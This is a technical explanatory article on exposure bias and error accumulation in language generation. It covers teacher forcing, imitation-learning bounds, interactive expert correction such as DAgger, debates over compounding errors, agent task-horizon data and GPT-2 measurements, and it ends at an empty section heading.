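# Exposure bias and error accumulation in language generation, and correction by an interactive expert

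## Training on correct text, generating from one's own

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each next word of someone else's text, so everything before that word is correct. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes. This may lead to error accumulation, in which one wrong word makes further wrong words more likely. Roboticists ran into the same problem decades ago with machines that learn by copying a human driver. Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the road, so their driving contains few examples of getting back to it. One remedy from robotics, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, has since spread to the training of large language models.

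### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, meaning all the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities along a text is the model's probability for the whole text, and training pushes that product up. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so for a text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ the quantity to minimise is

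$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A term is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

During training, everything the model conditions on comes from the training text. If the model predicts the fourth token badly, the loss goes up, but the model still predicts the fifth token from the correct first four, so the error doesn't affect later predictions. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is convenient because all the prefixes exist before training starts and a modern network can process every position of a text at once.

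No correct text is available during generation. At each step, the software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the prefix and repeats until it picks a special end token.

Suppose a student (a model in training) learns to count down from a single text, "9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1". After training, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to "6" and 0.02 to "5" when given "9 8 7". Greedy decoding always picks "6", but sampling picks "5" about once in fifty runs, and the student must then continue from "9 8 7 5". That prefix never appears in the training data, so no term of the training loss directly measures how the student continues from it.

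### Text as a sequence of decisions

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) defines imitation learning as a class of methods that reproduce desired behaviour from expert demonstrations. The most direct of these methods is behaviour cloning, which records what the expert did in each state and then fits a policy to those records by ordinary supervised learning. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. By this definition, a language model is already a policy, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) maps the correspondence item by item.

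| Imitation learning | Language generation | In the countdown |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prefix: the prompt plus all tokens so far | "9 8 7" |
| Action | Next token | "6" |
| Policy | The language model | 0.98 on "6", 0.02 on "5" |
| Transition | Appending the token to the prefix | "9 8 7" becomes "9 8 7 6" |
| Expert | Whoever or whatever wrote the training text | The author of the correct countdown |
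| Behaviour cloning | Teacher forcing | Predicting each digit of the correct countdown |
| Rollout | Text the model generates from its own earlier tokens | "9 8 7 5 …" |

The sixth row is an equivalence, not an analogy. If the penalty for each step of behaviour cloning is the negative log-probability of the expert's action, the behaviour cloning loss and the next-token loss are the same formula. The table includes no reward, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, uses the same correspondence but cautions that it does not reduce language modelling to classical reinforcement learning.

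Text is in some respects a much easier setting than driving. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the next state as the old state with the new token appended, with no randomness, and nothing further happens after the end token. No outside disturbance, such as ice or a crosswind on a road, can change the result. Researchers can return to any prefix exactly, as often as they like, and run thousands of rollouts without physical damage.

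But the student can only append text, so it cannot delete a mistake. A car that drifts left can steer back to a position the expert driver also occupied, whereas a countdown that skips the 6 keeps that omission in every later prefix. The student can apologize and start again, but it then conditions on both the mistake and the apology.

### Two losses that differ in one place

Write $s$ for a prefix, $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ for the expert's probability of choosing token $a$ there, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the student's. Arora and colleagues measure the student's error at one prefix as

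$$\ell(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_E(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

This is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the student matches the expert exactly at $s$. Averaged over the expert's choices, the ordinary next-token loss equals $\ell(s)$ plus the entropy of the expert's distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the expert is. Training the student does not change this entropy, so minimising one loss minimises the other.

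Summed over a text of $T$ steps, the error during training and the error during generation are

$$L_{\text{train}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E^{\,t}}\big[\ell(s)\big],\qquad L_{\text{gen}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta^{\,t}}\big[\ell(s)\big].$$

Here $d_E^{\,t}$ is the distribution of prefixes at step $t$ when the expert writes them, and $d_\theta^{\,t}$ is the distribution when the student does. The student, the expert and the penalty are the same in both cases. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows this with a single matching loss in which the designer chooses the source of the prefixes.

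Computing $L_{\text{train}}$ requires only a file of finished texts, since each text supplies both the prefixes and the expert's next tokens. Computing $L_{\text{gen}}$ requires the expert's choice at prefixes the expert never wrote, which such a file does not contain. $L_{\text{gen}}$ also depends on the decoding method. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can change it even when the model's parameters stay the same, because the two methods lead the student to different prefixes.

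An example with invented numbers shows how much the losses can differ in the countdown. Suppose two students both assign probability 0.98 to "6" after "9 8 7" and predict perfectly after every other prefix of the correct countdown. Both have a training loss of $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.020. One has learned the rule "subtract one from the last digit". After "9 8 7 5" it continues with "4 3 2 1", and if the expert would do the same, its generation loss is also about 0.020.

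The other student has in effect memorised a lookup table from whole prefixes to next digits. The table has no entry for "9 8 7 5", so the student guesses uniformly among nine digits. Every later prefix also contains the 5, so the table has no entry for those either. If the expert accepts only one digit at each step, each guess has a loss of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, which comes to about 8.8 over four more digits. Sampling reaches this branch in 2% of runs, so it adds roughly 0.18 to the generation loss. The total is near 0.20, about ten times the training loss, and no measurement on the correct text could have distinguished the two students.

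Perfect imitation would remove the problem. The student and expert start from the same prompt, so if the student matches the expert exactly, their first tokens have the same distribution. Their prefixes at step 2 then have the same distribution too, and so on to the end of the text. If $L_{\text{train}}$ is exactly zero, then $d_\theta^{\,t}=d_E^{\,t}$ at every step and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is also zero. Exposure bias therefore causes harm through small imitation errors, which every real model makes.

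### From steering a van to naming the problem

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera and laser images. This first version, from 1988, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each labelled with the correct steering direction, although people often cite it as the first success of learning from a human driver. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a person's driving, but saw that the network would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake, which accurate driving does not supply.

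The follow-up, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, did use a human driver, and about five minutes of driving was enough. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the view if the van were elsewhere on the road or pointed the wrong way. For each new image, a simple steering model calculated the direction that would return the van to the driver's intended course. The network could therefore learn from labeled examples of recovery without anyone having to drive off course.

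This trick depends on geometry, which text lacks. No formula converts the right token after "9 8 7 6" into the right token after "9 8 7 5". In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues considered it generally intractable to compute the best next word given the words a model has produced so far.

Williams and Zipser (1989) introduced the term teacher forcing in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on networks whose outputs feed back in as inputs. They defined it as replacing a unit's actual output with the correct value in later computation, whenever a correct value exists. They said the technique itself was already in frequent use. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reprints their definition.

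In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues pointed out that when a model generates text, an early mistake becomes an input and can put the model in a part of the state space that training never covered. They proposed feeding the model some of its own tokens during training. A few months later, Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term "exposure bias" for the problem that arises when a model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own ...".

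In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to label short slices of recorded speech. It got 15.0% of the slices wrong when it received the correct previous labels, as in training, and 46.0% wrong when it had to rely on its own previous labels.

The first figure comes from a validation set and the second from a test set, so they are not strictly comparable. The difference between the sets probably matters little, because a network trained only on its own predictions scored 34.6% and 35.8% on the same two measurements. The task is also an extreme case. The same label often repeats over many slices, so copying the previous label works very well as long as that label is guaranteed to be correct. The researchers suspected that their network had learned to rely on the previous label and paid too little attention to the sound.

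### A mismatch and its possible effect

Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias and, in the same passage, asserted that errors "will quickly accumulate" because of it. Much later writing treats the two as one thing, and a good deal of confusion follows from that. Arora and colleagues separate them in their introduction: exposure bias is the difference between the prefixes of training and the prefixes of generation, and the cascade of errors is a side effect that might occur. (They then go on to formalise exposure bias through the errors that accumulate, which shows how easily the two run together.)

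Any imperfect model that trains by teacher forcing and generates from its own output has this mismatch, including both of the countdown students. Whether errors accumulate depends on what the model does when it reaches an unfamiliar prefix. One student recovers from a single mistake and continues counting, while the other keeps making mistakes. Which student a large language model resembles is an empirical question, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge an active debate, with published results on both sides.

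The countdown example is misleading in one respect. It has only one training text, so every correct prefix is familiar and every incorrect one is new. In ordinary language, almost any long prefix is new to the model, even a correct one. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different strings of 20 words. Language models routinely cope with new prefixes. Exposure bias concerns prefixes that contain a model's characteristic mistakes, which may hardly ever appear in training text.

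### Asking an expert at the student's own prefixes

In interactive expert correction, the student generates its own text, and an expert labels each prefix the student reached, including those that contain mistakes. The expert may be a person, a program or a stronger language model, and the label is the token it would have chosen next, or its probabilities over tokens. A file of finished texts has no such labels for the student's own prefixes. The student trains on the labels and generates again, because a changed student reaches different prefixes. In the countdown example, "9 8 7 5" now enters the training data with the expert's answer. The classic form of the procedure is the DAgger algorithm of 2011. Song and Zheng describe its present-day counterpart with a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own finished solution no longer fits what the student has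 written, so the training procedure queries the teacher on the student's flawed draft. This requires an expert who is available throughout training and can still give good advice after someone else's mistake. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student in that situation.

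## How quickly errors can build up

A student that departs from its expert once in every thousand tokens in training might make one mistake in a thousand-token text that it writes itself, or several hundred, and the training loss alone doesn't determine which. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of extra mistakes from behaviour cloning grows with the square of the text's length.

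### The quadratic bound

Suppose that the expert always picks the same token at a given prefix, and that each step of a text has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong token and 0 for a right one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ writes a text of $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the student picks a different token from the expert at step $t$ of the expert's own text. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the average of these chances, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.

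The student and the expert start from the same prompt. As long as the student picks the same tokens as the expert, every prefix it continues is one the expert also wrote. The probability that it first picks a different token at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. The probability that it has done so at or before step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$, which cannot exceed $T\varepsilon$.

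If the student has not departed by step $t$, it pays what the expert pays there. If it has, the training error gives no information about what it does next, so the proof assumes the worst: the student pays 1 where the expert would have paid 0. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is then no more than the chance of having departed. Adding up all the steps gives

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t)\;\le\;T\cdot T\varepsilon\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

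If a student is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, the total error is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\varepsilon$, because late mistakes have few remaining steps to affect. The total reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$ only if all the mistakes happen at the very start.

That can happen. Take a request for a reply in French, where the first token settles the language of everything that follows. There are three kinds of state: the start, a reply under way in French, and a reply under way in English. The student begins in English with probability $T\varepsilon$ and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. On the expert's texts it errs at only one step in $T$, so its average error is $\varepsilon$. But the expert never began in English, so the student has no example of switching back, and it carries on in English at a cost of 1 per token. Its expected total cost is

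$$(1-T\varepsilon)\,J(\pi_E)+T\varepsilon\cdot T .$$

If the expert's cost is zero, the extra cost is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the same expression for the example from the 2010 paper, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

### Alternating digits

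A student can also reach quadratic growth without putting all its slips at the start. Ross and colleagues quote a result that Kääriäinen published in 2006, for a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ when it receives the correct previous item, the expected number of mistakes when it runs on its own output can be as high as

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

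A student that writes the string "0 1 0 1 0 1 …" produces exactly this number. Suppose it has learned to write whichever digit it did not write last, and that with probability $\varepsilon$ it slips and repeats the last digit instead. After one slip it alternates perfectly, but out of phase with the target, so every digit is wrong until a second slip puts it back in phase. Let $p_t$ be the chance that digit $t$ is wrong. Either the previous digit was wrong and the student did not slip, or the previous digit was right and it did:

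$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t=\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big).$$

Adding up $p_1$ to $p_T$ gives the formula. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the numbers are as follows.

| Length $T$ | Mistakes if each slip spoiled one token ($T\varepsilon$) | Mistakes by Kääriäinen's formula | The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
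| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 4,750 | 100,000 |

As the text grows from 10 to 100 tokens, the number of errors rises almost a hundredfold. Growth then slows, because a student that has slipped many times is as likely to be in phase as out of it, so about half of its digits are wrong. The bound equals the number of tokens in the text at $T=1{,}000$ and exceeds it for longer texts, so from that length on it rules nothing out.

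The quadratic growth also depends on how the text is scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the bound, up to a constant, as $R\,T\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the most that a whole text can gain or lose. If every token is scored separately, $R$ is $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$. If a grader only passes or fails the finished answer, $R$ is 1, and the extra chance of failing is at most about $T\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in next-token training, can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions.

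### Handing over to the expert one step later

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound assumes the worst case, in which every departure from the expert ruins the rest of the text. Ross and colleagues prove a finer bound that also depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This quantity measures the task's recoverability, and a small $u$ means that a competent writer could limit the damage.

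The proof compares texts with two authors. For a text of three steps, there are four ways to share the work:

- the expert writes all three tokens;
- the student writes the first token and the expert writes the other two;
- the student writes the first two and the expert writes the last;
- the student writes all three.

The handover moves one step later with each line, and the student's total extra cost is the sum of the three increases from one line to the next. When the handover moves past step $t$, the student still writes everything before that step and the expert still writes everything after it, so the only change is who picks token $t$. If the student picks what the expert would have picked, the cost does not change. Otherwise, it rises by at most $u$.

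In a text of $T$ steps there are $T$ such increases. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ for the average chance that the student departs from the expert at a prefix the student itself wrote. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}} .$$

The $\varepsilon$ in $T^2\varepsilon$ is averaged over the expert's prefixes and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ over the student's, so the two errors differ in the same way as the training and generation losses. Ross and colleagues write both errors as $\varepsilon$, which hides this difference and makes the bound with $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ look like a straightforward improvement, with $u$ in place of one factor of $T$.

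The alternating digits show how far apart $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ and $\varepsilon$ can be. If the expert always gives the correct digit for the position, it repairs the sequence at once, so $u$ is 1, the lowest value one could hope for. The student still makes 284 mistakes in 1,000 tokens, because $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is 0.284 while $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. So a small $u$ does not protect a student trained only on correct text. When $u$ is small, errors grow linearly if the student also has a low error on its own prefixes, and DAgger is a method for reducing that error.

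### A clumsy word and a false premise

In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the new bound is no better than the old one. Ross and colleagues give two situations in which $u$ stays small. In the first, the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, so one wrong action adds at most 1. In the second, the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in without the error, so $u$ does not grow with the length of the text. For example, if the damage from an error halves at each step once the expert has taken over, the total is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots$, which never exceeds 2.

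In much of ordinary prose, a mistake need not affect the text that follows. If a student model writes "the price went bigger", it has produced one clumsy word. A good writer who takes over from there can finish the article without the mistake causing any more problems, whether 200 or 20,000 words remain.

Now suppose that the student is proving something about an odd number $n$ and writes "since $n$ is even". If the proof has to stand as written, even a perfect mathematician who takes over at the next token cannot save it, and $u$ is the value of everything that remains. If the format allows second thoughts, the mathematician writes "correction: $n$ is odd" and loses only a line or two. So the same false premise can have a large or a small $u$, depending on whether the reader accepts a retraction. (An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file has no such option.)

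Because $u$ is a maximum over all mistakes, a single fatal token in a task makes it large even if nearly every other mistake is harmless, and the bound then exaggerates the typical damage. The value of $u$ also depends on what the expert could do after a mistake, which may be far more than the student can do. The countdown has a small $u$, but this doesn't help the student with the lookup table.

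### The claim that long answers are doomed

Outside the research literature, the best-known argument about accumulating errors is simpler than either bound. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has some probability of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. In the notation used so far, an answer of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability

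$$P(\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)^T .$$

LeCun concluded on his slide that auto-regressive language models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the same claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If the formula holds, the chance of a fully correct answer falls quickly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that it halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

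This argument differs from Ross and Bagnell's because the formula gives the probability of making no mistakes and does not account for what the model does after one. Both countdown students complete the sequence correctly with probability 0.98, although one recovers from a slip and the other does not. The formula would still apply to a model with no exposure bias if its chance of error were constant and it could not repair errors.

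Miranda agrees with the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

Let $e_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ given that everything so far is correct. The chance of an error-free text is the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$, whether or not the errors are independent. This product falls exponentially toward zero if $e_t$ stays constant, but there is little reason to expect that of text, because many tokens merely finish a word or a stock phrase and only a few involve a real decision. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and the other tokens are safe. The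 answer is fully correct about 90% of the time. With a 1% risk at every token, it would be fully correct about 0.004% of the time.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ from how often a model disagrees with a reference text further assumes that every disagreement is an error. LeCun's slide shows a whole tree of correct answers, so by his definition, taking a different branch of that tree from the reference is not an error. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* likewise argued that an output can take many paths and still be acceptable, as long as it stays consistent with the path it is on.

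The most damaging reply concerns repair. Another participant in that discussion pointed to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can put down a wrong result, notice the problem and replace it, so the chance of a correct final answer can go up as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes to test this with a model of two states, on track and off track. If $r$ is the chance per step of getting back on track, the chance of being on track at step $T$ works out as

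$$\frac{r}{\varepsilon+r}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\,(1-\varepsilon-r)^T .$$

With $r=0$ this is LeCun's formula. With $r=\varepsilon$ it describes the alternating digits, where the probability settles at one half. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $r=0.01$, the probability levels off at about 91% as the text gets longer, whereas LeCun's formula gives about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens at the same $\varepsilon$. Even a small chance of repair therefore changes the conclusion when only the end state of the text matters. If any wrong token counts as failure, LeCun's formula still applies.

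The LessWrong discussion also contains a better argument for LeCun's position than his own formula. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, then as a sample from the model gets longer, the probability that humans would have written it shrinks exponentially relative to that of typical human text of the same length. A long enough sample is therefore unlike anything in the training data, so the model has no examples of how to continue it correctly. This argument describes exposure bias in terms of the KL divergence.

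The answer in the thread was that improbable text need not be bad text. A model only needs to continue sensibly from the text so far, not reproduce one of the long texts a human would have written. The defender partly agreed. He expected grammar never to break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, but he expected more trouble with scientific papers, whose authors remove their mistakes before publication. This seems the most useful form of the worry, because it ties the danger to a specific gap in the training data.

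### Failure per minute of human work

Tests of AI agents, programs in which a language model takes many actions in a row, provide a rough check on how quickly errors build up. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

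Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, a task of length $t$ succeeds with probability $2^{-t/h}$, so doubling the length squares the success rate. This has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. But the hazard differs from LeCun's error rate because METR's agents can check and revise their work, so it includes only the failures that remain after any repair. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

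If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.322$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% horizons of the models it tested at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard implies.

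In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves, $\exp(-(t/s)^k)$, in a reanalysis, where $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls as the task goes on if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Under Ord's new interpretation, an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task, which is the opposite of error accumulation.

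The curves don't support that conclusion, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that on half of all tasks an agent gets through each hour with probability 0.9, and on the other half with probability 0.5. The hazard is constant within each task, but the overall success rates for one, two and three hours are 70%, 53% and 43%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, about three quarters by the start of the third hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves it in general in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted $k$ was still 0.53.

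Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises within a task. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example, both one-hour runs succeed with probability $(0.81+0.25)/2=0.53$, which equals the two-hour success rate. If the hazard rises within a task, two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed, because only the long run includes the more dangerous second hour.

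Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data, and no model showed a falling hazard in the main analyses. In the older data release, runs from separate batches suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. Results from the newer release are much less clear. They suggested a rising hazard for three of five models, but for none of ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but so would tasks that get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, and these data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

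*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses a cleaner test, varying the number of steps within one kind of task. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell geometrically with length, as $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ does. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then dropped. The rate of decay depended on the kind of task nearly as much as on the model, and success fell faster on cipher tasks than on ledger tasks. Exponential decay is thus a fair description of many tasks, but a model's $\varepsilon$ varies with the kind of task.

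Long tasks can still be within reach. Ten models in the newer METR release have 50% horizons of 100 minutes or more. If such a task takes an agent 50,000 tokens (an invented but moderate figure), a 50% success rate under the formula requires an unrepaired error rate of about 1 in 72,000 tokens, far below the 1% or 0.1% used in the usual illustrations. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and METR's 2025 paper found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. The formula sets no lower limit on $\varepsilon$, so the length of task that models can manage can grow exponentially over time, even though each model's chance of success falls exponentially with length.

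At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the hazard model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 87 seconds, while a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$ puts it at about 5 seconds. METR's 2025 data were too sparse to measure even 95% horizons with confidence.

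## Measuring whether a language model suffers from it

When a model fails more often on longer tasks, its errors may be accumulating, or the longer tasks may contain harder steps. A more direct test is to keep the model fixed and change only the text it continues. If the model predicts worse after its own text than after an expert's, exposure bias is harming its predictions somewhat. If the gap grows as the text gets longer, errors are accumulating.

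### The procedure

1. Take a set of prompts and collect the expert's continuation of each.
2. Let the student continue the same prompts, with the decoding method it will use in practice.
3. At every position in both sets of texts, compare the student's next-token probabilities with the expert's, for instance by the KL divergence $\ell(s)$.
4. Average the results position by position and plot both averages against length.

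The two curves plot the per-step terms that sum to $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{gen}}$. If they coincide, the mismatch in prefixes does no harm. If the curve for the student's own text stays a constant distance above the other, the mismatch makes every step somewhat worse, but the harm does not accumulate, since only a widening gap indicates accumulation.

Comparing the student with the expert is the difficult part, because finished texts contain no expert predictions at the student's own prefixes. Researchers therefore either use a second language model as the expert or pick a task in which a program can compute the right answer from any point. Much of the disagreement about exposure bias comes from this choice.

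### GPT-2 against a fine-tuned GPT-2

Arora and colleagues made the comparison in 2022 with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 as the student. The expert was a GPT-2 further trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The student received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages from that collection and continued each passage until it produced the end token or the text reached 512 tokens.

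Their main measure is the excess error, the percentage by which the student's total loss on its own prefixes exceeds its total loss on the same number of expert prefixes:

$$\text{excess error}=100\cdot\frac{L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}} .$$

For the countdown student that learned the rule, this is 0%. For the one with the lookup table, it is about 870%.

Whether GPT-2 suffered from exposure bias depended heavily on the decoding method. Besides greedy decoding, Arora and colleagues tried beam search, which kept the five most probable partial texts at each step, and several kinds of sampling. A temperature above 1 makes the token probabilities more even before sampling. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p.

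| Decoding method | Excess error | Share of four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

(The caption of their plot puts greedy decoding at over 70%, which does not match the 61% in their table.)

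The excess error grew roughly in proportion to length. Arora and colleagues call the growth in total error near-quadratic and take it as confirmation of the theory behind the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound. The growth is faster than linear, but the quadratic part is small. The bound allows an excess error of up to around 46,000% after about 460 generated tokens. The measured excess was 61%, which makes the student's total loss 1.6 times what it would be with no accumulation.

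The theorem doesn't cover this measurement because it assumes that the penalty at each step is at most 1, and KL divergence has no upper limit. If the expert is evenly split between two tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of one in a million and the other nearly everything, the KL divergence at that prefix is about 6.2. A few such prefixes can dominate an average. The proof also needs the training loss to be at least as large as the chance of a wrong action, but KL divergence can be smaller. Between a 50/50 and a 60/40 distribution it is only 0.02, although the probability of each token differs by 0.1.

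The choice of expert causes a different problem. The student learned from general web text and the expert had specialised in Wikipedia, so part of the measured error is a difference in style. The expert had probably already seen the passages the prompts came from, since they were in the training split of WikiText-103. But like the student, it had trained only on finished human text, so the student's rambling continuations were unlike its training data. A large divergence between these two small models on such text therefore doesn't establish that the student is the one making the mistake.

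Arora and colleagues also argued that the repetitive text under greedy decoding must come from accumulated error, because the per-step error on expert prefixes is the same for all decoding methods. But greedy decoding can produce repetition even when the model has no error. If a student has learned perfectly that a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.6, greedy decoding writes "heads" for ever, while real tosses would include plenty of tails. Decoding can therefore lead to both repetition and unusual prefixes without one causing the other.

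The ranking in the table is also imperfect, since beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition. Less repetition isn't always closer to human writing, either. On another of the paper's measures, how often a token repeats one of the preceding 128, human text scored 0.43, almost the same as greedy decoding (0.44) and well above sampling at temperature 1.2 (0.23).

### Nearly equal losses, very different rollouts

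The usual score for a language model is perplexity, the exponential of its average next-token loss on text it has not trained on. Like the training loss, perplexity uses only expert prefixes. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the per-step error on expert prefixes, but at only 0.40 with the generation loss per token.

The first correlation is true almost by definition, because log perplexity and that per-step error differ only by a constant. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues computed each quantity up to a given length and then varied the length, so the correlation describes how the quantities change along a text. Testing whether perplexity ranks different models in the wrong order would instead require comparing many models.

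Training noise provides better evidence that the loss can fail to reflect performance over long rollouts. Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples, so each update contains some chance variation. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) followed networks through behaviour cloning and found that these updates had a negligible effect on the cloning loss but made the reward from long rollouts swing sharply. They traced the swings to small changes in the policy, whose effects grew as each action altered the situation for the next. Many standard remedies failed, but replacing the current parameters with an exponential moving average, which gives recent values more weight, worked surprisingly well. They observed both the swings and the improvement in continuous control and language generation.

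A single saved version of a model can therefore look good or bad in rollouts by luck. A difference in rollout quality between two training methods means little unless it is larger than the swings between neighbouring saved versions from one training run.

### Swapping in human prefixes

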